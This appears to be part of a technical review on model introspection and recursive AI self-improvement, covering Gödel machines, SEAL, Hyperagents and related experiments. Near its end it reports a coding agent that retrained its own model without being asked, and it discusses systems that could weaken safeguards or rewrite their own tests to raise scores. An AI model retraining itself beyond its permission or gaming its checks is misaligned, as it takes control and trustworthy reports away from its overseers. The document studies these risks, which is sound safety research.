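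| Stage of the model's training | Classifier (% correct) | Model's own answer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

The early model contained the information but could not report it. Even with random weights, before any training, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time. The effects of a disturbance therefore spread through the network without training, and the model only has to learn to detect them. The finished model's score also depended on the layer, falling to 37.7 per cent when the disturbance came a few layers later.

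The finished base model succeeded without the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that base models could not tell injections from control trials. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Base models tend to answer "yes" whether or not there is an injection, which doesn't affect a choice between nine sentences.

An accurate report can also depend on the wrong information. In earlier studies, models learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues showed that classifiers with access only to the input predicted these labels just as well. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this problem by training models on signals that researchers deliberately changed, so that the models' reports depend more on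 the signal itself. It leaves open whether models without this training have access to information that an outside model lacks.

### Networks that predict their own hidden states

Researchers can also build self-prediction into training. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers extra outputs that had to match the values in one or more of their own hidden layers. The loss was

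$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ the list of $n$ hidden values and $\hat a$ the network's prediction of them. The settings $w_c$ and $w_s$ determine how much each task counts.

Training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the hidden values easier to predict. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 1 for one image and 3 for another, and the network predicts 2 both times, so the average squared error is 1. If training moves the hidden values to 1.5 and 2.5, the same prediction has an average squared error of 0.25.

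Premakumar and colleagues expected self-prediction to make the networks simpler, and tested this on handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. After removing the extra outputs, they measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the last layer and by the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many parameters a solution effectively uses. Both were lower with self-prediction in all three tasks, and the local learning coefficient generally fell further as self-prediction counted for more in training.

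The simpler networks were slightly more accurate on film reviews, but not on digits or photographs. When self-prediction counted for too much, the smaller digit networks failed to learn the digits at all, and the complexity measure became meaningless.

It is unclear how much of a self-model these networks acquired. In the digit network, the output layer receives the hidden values it has to predict, so it could pass them through, as a value-fed quine can. Nothing in the network uses the predictions. The self-predicting networks were compared with networks that had no second task, so the simplification might not depend on self-prediction. Training a network to predict another network's hidden values, or directly penalising large differences in its own, would help to settle this.

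### What weight access adds and leaves out

None of the models in these experiments received its own weights, so limited self-knowledge doesn't require them. Access to weights would let a model test its explanations of its own behavior. Without that access, a model that reports a preference for quiet washing machines can't check whether the preference caused its choice. If it had a copy of its weights and could run it, it could weaken the part it suspects and see whether the choice changes, much as Qwen3.5-27B tested its diagnosis of a damaged copy. It could also run the copy to predict long answers that it can't simulate in one pass, but this would require generating those answers.

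Weights alone don't show what a network is currently computing. Injecting a concept changes the network's hidden state but not its weights, so a model that had access to all its weights but none of its activations could not detect the injection. The model would also have to work out what its weights do, and the early model that Atkinson and colleagues trained shows that a network can use information in its weights without being able to describe it.

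A file of its own weights gives a network no privileged knowledge, since another model could read the same file. The file also goes out of date when the network changes. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved some self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

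## Can a model's changes to itself build on one another?

If a model improves itself ten times, the ten gains may simply add up. They compound only if a change makes the system better at finding the next one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this "recursive gain", which a system shows if it helps to build a successor that needs less effort for the next improvement, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same effort.

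The table shows three systems that all gain 10 points in the first round, on a scale with no maximum.

| Round | Each gain half the last | Constant gains | Each gain 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 122.5 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 138.1 |
| 10 | 120.0 | 200 | 432.5 |

The systems look the same after one round, so one successful self-edit can't show whether gains will compound. Later scores can also mislead. Gains may shrink because the remaining problems are harder, even though the system is getting better at improving itself, or grow because someone gave it more computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs the strength of the feedback against the rising difficulty of further progress to calculate a "reproduction number", which is much like the multipliers behind the table's columns (0.5, 1 and 1.25).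 When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next.

A more direct test gives the original and changed systems the same model to improve and the same budget. If the model gains 10 points with the original system and 12.5 with the changed one, the change has made the system better at improving models. Fan and colleagues' eight self-rewriting sessions couldn't provide this evidence because each started from the original weights.

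*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a stricter standard, self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise as the technology improves. If doubling a system's ability doubles the pace at which it finds improvements, its ability grows at a constant percentage rate, so its gains compound but don't meet this standard.

Whether gains compound also depends on which changes the system keeps. Researchers have tried three ways to choose which to keep: requiring a proof, giving better versions more running time, and testing each change.

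### Demanding a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and a utility function, which scores how well things are expected to go from now on. A program can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code.

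The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the program runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The value of leaving the program alone includes the value of anything it might find by searching further. Suppose a rewrite is worth 110 and continuing to search is worth 115, after allowing for the time it takes. The machine can't prove that the rewrite is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine does accept is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. The utility of a rewrite also includes its effect on all later rewrites, so the machine can accept a change that lowers performance today if it speeds up later improvement enough.

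A Gödel machine's weakness is that it must ignore any change it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Many others have proofs too long to find. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which clearly saves more time than the change takes. Changing a language model's weights is much harder to justify this way. To prove that an edit will help with unseen mathematics problems, the machine would need axioms about what those problems will be like and a proof about billions of weights. If the axioms described the problems wrongly, a valid proof could still lead the machine to make a harmful edit.

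### Giving better versions more running time

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's method in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* needs no proofs. It keeps a collection of versions of a network, starting with a randomly initialised one similar to the SRWM. It picks a version, lets it run and change itself for a while, and adds the result to the collection. Versions with a higher average reward are exponentially more likely to run again.

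In the simplest test, a network had to choose between an option that gave a reward of 1 and an option that gave no reward. After about 40 rounds, the method found a version that always chose correctly. Hill-climbing with random noise did equally well. But on Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill-climbing and learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps.

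Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the Cartpole result as a sign that the method selects for good ways of self-modifying as well as good balancing, which would mean that the changes build on one another. But the network's update rule may instead produce more useful changes than random noise does from the first round onwards. Comparing the changes that early and late versions make from the same starting weights would help to settle this.

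The method needs a reward to rank the versions, but the reward measures current performance, so selection can favour a version that improves more slowly. Suppose version A scores 60 and gains 1 point per round, while version B scores 57 and gains 3. Selection favours A, although B would overtake it in two rounds.

*Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) examines this problem with a small simulation. Each system has a hidden ability to improve, which drifts at random and tends to fade, and a visible performance that depends on the past values of that ability. In the best of ten runs, the hidden ability peaked at about time 0.25, but differences in performance were clearest at about time 1. Copying the best performer at that point would mean copying a system that had already lost some of its ability to improve. Yom therefore proposes judging a system by its later performance but copying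 an earlier version of it.

Another remedy is to judge a system by its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine does this for programs that edit their own code, because a program's benchmark score did not match its potential for self-improvement. This comes closer to measuring whether improvements build on one another, but it takes a lot of computation because it requires producing the descendants before testing them.

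### Testing each change

Most recent systems test a change and keep it if it scores well enough. The program in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts as a single coding agent, a language model with tools for writing software. It edits its own code, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. The paper argues that a version that scores better is also better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task. This argument doesn't apply as easily to weight edits, because a model that solves more school mathematics problems may be no better at finding a useful direction in a weight matrix.

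Testing an edit requires far less than proving that it helps, but a useless edit can pass a test by luck. If each useless edit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 per cent. Each bad edit that passes also becomes part of the system that makes the next edit.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk by giving the whole series of edits a single error budget. A budget of 5 per cent could allow the first edit a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on, halving each time. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting an edit that doesn't help then stays below 5 per cent, however long the series. But by the tenth edit the allowance is only about 0.005 per cent, so the system must either run much larger tests or miss many small improvements. Reducing the allowance more slowly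 would ease this problem but not remove it.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method meant to make a model better at changing itself. The model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training examples and sometimes settings, and gradient descent turns it into a LoRA.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn short passages well enough to answer questions about them without seeing the passages again. For each of 50 passages, it wrote five lists of statements that follow from the text. The training program made a separate copy of the model for each list, trained the copy on the passage and the list, and tested it on questions about the passage. It then discarded the copies and trained the original model to write lists like the best one for each passage. One round took 750 training runs,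 three for each list, and about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

The table shows accuracy after two rounds, on passages the model had not practised on. In the last column, one training run covered 200 passages.

| Training text | One passage at a time (% correct) | 200 passages at once (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and statements by the original Qwen | 39.7 | 41.0 |
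| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and statements by Qwen after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Zweiger and colleagues emphasise the rise from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, but statements written by the original Qwen account for 6.2 points of it. Learning to write better statements added the other 7.3 points. With 200 passages at once, this learning added only 2.8 points. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's statements is about seven questions out of 974 in the first column, though it is larger in the second.

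The 7.3 points are the part relevant to compounding, because they come from the model getting better at changing itself. After the first round, the improved model writes the lists used for training in the second round. However, further rounds brought diminishing returns, and people designed the procedure for training on successful lists.

A second experiment used visual puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. Llama-3.2-1B chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. The share of its self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20 per cent before SEAL training to 72.5 per cent afterwards. A configuration designed by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked puzzles that this configuration could solve. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each.

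In normal use, SEAL would keep its updates instead of discarding the copies. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. Forgetting limits the total gain even when gains add rather than compound. If each update adds 10 units of knowledge but erases a tenth of the existing knowledge, the total levels off at 100. SEAL's training did not reward the model for keeping old knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising forgetting, which worked for the SRWM on small image tasks.

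### When the model also chooses the method

SEAL's model followed an instruction that people had written, such as "list the implications of this passage". *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) let Qwen3-8B write the instruction itself and choose the training settings. In one version, the model also had access to an archive of the two best and two worst instructions so far. The archive started with instructions written by people.

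| Rounds of training | Best human instruction (% correct) | Model's own (% correct) | Model's own, with archive (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The steep rise in the last column is largely the correction of an early mistake rather than compounding. The model started so low mainly because it had chosen a learning rate that damaged its copies, and the archive helped it correct this. It never wrote an instruction good enough to replace the top two in the archive, both of which came from people. Its proposals also became almost identical, as their similarity score rose from 0.81 to 0.98, which left it little to select from.

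Accuracy also fell every round with the best human instruction, which suggests that repeated training on the model's own text caused some of the decline. Cheong and colleagues left the original passages out of the training text to isolate the effect of what the model wrote. Including them, as SEAL did, might have kept the model more stable. They also used settings tuned for SEAL's model on a different model, so the decline may not be a general feature of self-directed training.

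### Systems whose editor stays the same

Self-training doesn't suit every task. In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) found that applying SEAL to every question raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about passages from 4.0 to 46.7 per cent, but cut its accuracy in mathematics from 52.6 to 15.8 per cent. They trained a model to choose between answering directly, training itself by one of five methods, and reusing the result of earlier training. Overall accuracy rose from 25.6 to 51.0 per cent. They had selected questions on which self-training usually helps, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

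Agentic-TTT keeps the base model fixed and stores each training result as a separate LoRA, so one update can't erase another. The model gains more skills this way, but its updates don't compound and it doesn't get better at acquiring skills, because every new LoRA starts from the same base model and the part of the system that chooses what to do next doesn't learn while in use.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combined changes to a model's weights with changes to the code around it. The task was to identify the right criminal charge, out of 191, from a description of a Chinese legal case. Code changes raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 per cent, mostly by building and tuning a standard text classifier. When progress stalled, the system trained the model to write better classification programs, and accuracy reached 70.1 per cent. This training ran the programs on the test cases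 used for the final score, so the 70.1 per cent may partly reflect fitting to those cases.

The combination also beat code changes alone at speeding up a GPU program and at removing noise from biological data. But these gains could not compound, because the changes were made to gpt-oss-120b's weights, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose them, stayed the same. Despite its title, SIA is closer to Astra editing Qwen than to a model improving itself.

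### Improving the improver

The best evidence that a system's changes to itself can build on one another comes from one that changes its code but not its weights. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built programs with two parts, one that solves a task and one that edits the whole program, including itself. Both parts use a fixed language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the editing part had improved, using a comparison much like the direct test described above. They took editors from earlier runs on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing goals for robots. Each editor had 50 attempts to improve a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task it had never worked on. The editors could not change themselves during this test. The original editor typically achieved no gain, whereas the editors from earlier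 runs achieved large gains. When the researchers transferred only one part at a time, almost all of the benefit came from the editor rather than the part that solves tasks.

So earlier changes made later changes more effective, even in a new subject. The improved editors had added a lasting memory and a record of which versions performed well, which are useful for almost any improvement task.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. The original grading program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an editor that had learned to fix formats could raise the score a lot just by doing that. The same fault affected the paper task, where scores rose from 0 to 0.71. If about half the papers were accepted, random guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The robot task is somewhat more convincing, since an editor that could change itself reached 0.37, compared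 with 0.21 for one that could not.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. They have shown that an improved editor can outperform the original, but not that the gains from one editor to the next stay the same or grow.

No weight-editing experiment described here has passed an equally direct test. SEAL comes closest. Its model learned to write better training data for itself, but its progress soon slowed. Zhang and Li's system, in which the edited model writes the next edit, would be well suited to the comparison. Experimenters could give an edited model and the original the same starting weights to edit and the same number of attempts, then see which finds the better edit.

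### What a test of skill can miss

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite, and worst where a model has to judge itself. This is a problem for safety, because no comparable check exists for honesty or for refusing dangerous requests.

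A weight edit can raise a model's mathematics score while weakening a safeguard. Many successful edits weaken or reverse a direction, and if that direction overlapped with the one that makes the model refuse requests, a mathematics test would not reveal the damage. The statistical guarantee from Wu and colleagues has the same limitation because it covers only the objective chosen for testing. Even a Gödel machine protects only the values in its utility function.

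Adding safety tests helps, but small losses in safety can still build up undetected. Suppose each edit lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 1 percentage point, and the test has a standard error of 2 points. Comparing each version with the one before it will usually miss the drop, yet after 20 edits the rate may be 20 points lower. Comparing every version with the original model would catch the decline much sooner.

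The test also needs protection, since a system that can rewrite its test can raise its score by making the test easier. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the programs could not change how the researchers scored them or how the system chose which versions to build on. Chen and colleagues say that few systems both improve themselves without human review and modify their own standard of success, but that the safety stakes are highest for systems that do both.

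### Who approves a modified model?

In most of the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed, each change is scored by an automatic test, while people check the results and decide what to deploy. Alternatively, a person could review every change, or the system could approve and apply its own changes, as Zhang and Li's system does whenever an edit improves the score.

Approval can also fail because nobody expected the weights to change. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent had retrained the model it ran on without being asked. Permission to fix software therefore shouldn't automatically include permission to train the model behind it or to deploy the new version.

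Frequent changes make review harder. Testing one of SEAL's self-edits takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a model that learned from every document it read could produce hundreds of new versions a day. A thorough safety evaluation of each version would take far longer than the training. One compromise is to let changes accumulate in a copy and evaluate the copy before it replaces the model in use. Storing each change as a separate LoRA, as Agentic-TTT does, makes it easy to remove a change that turns out to be harmful, as long as no later change was trained on top of it.
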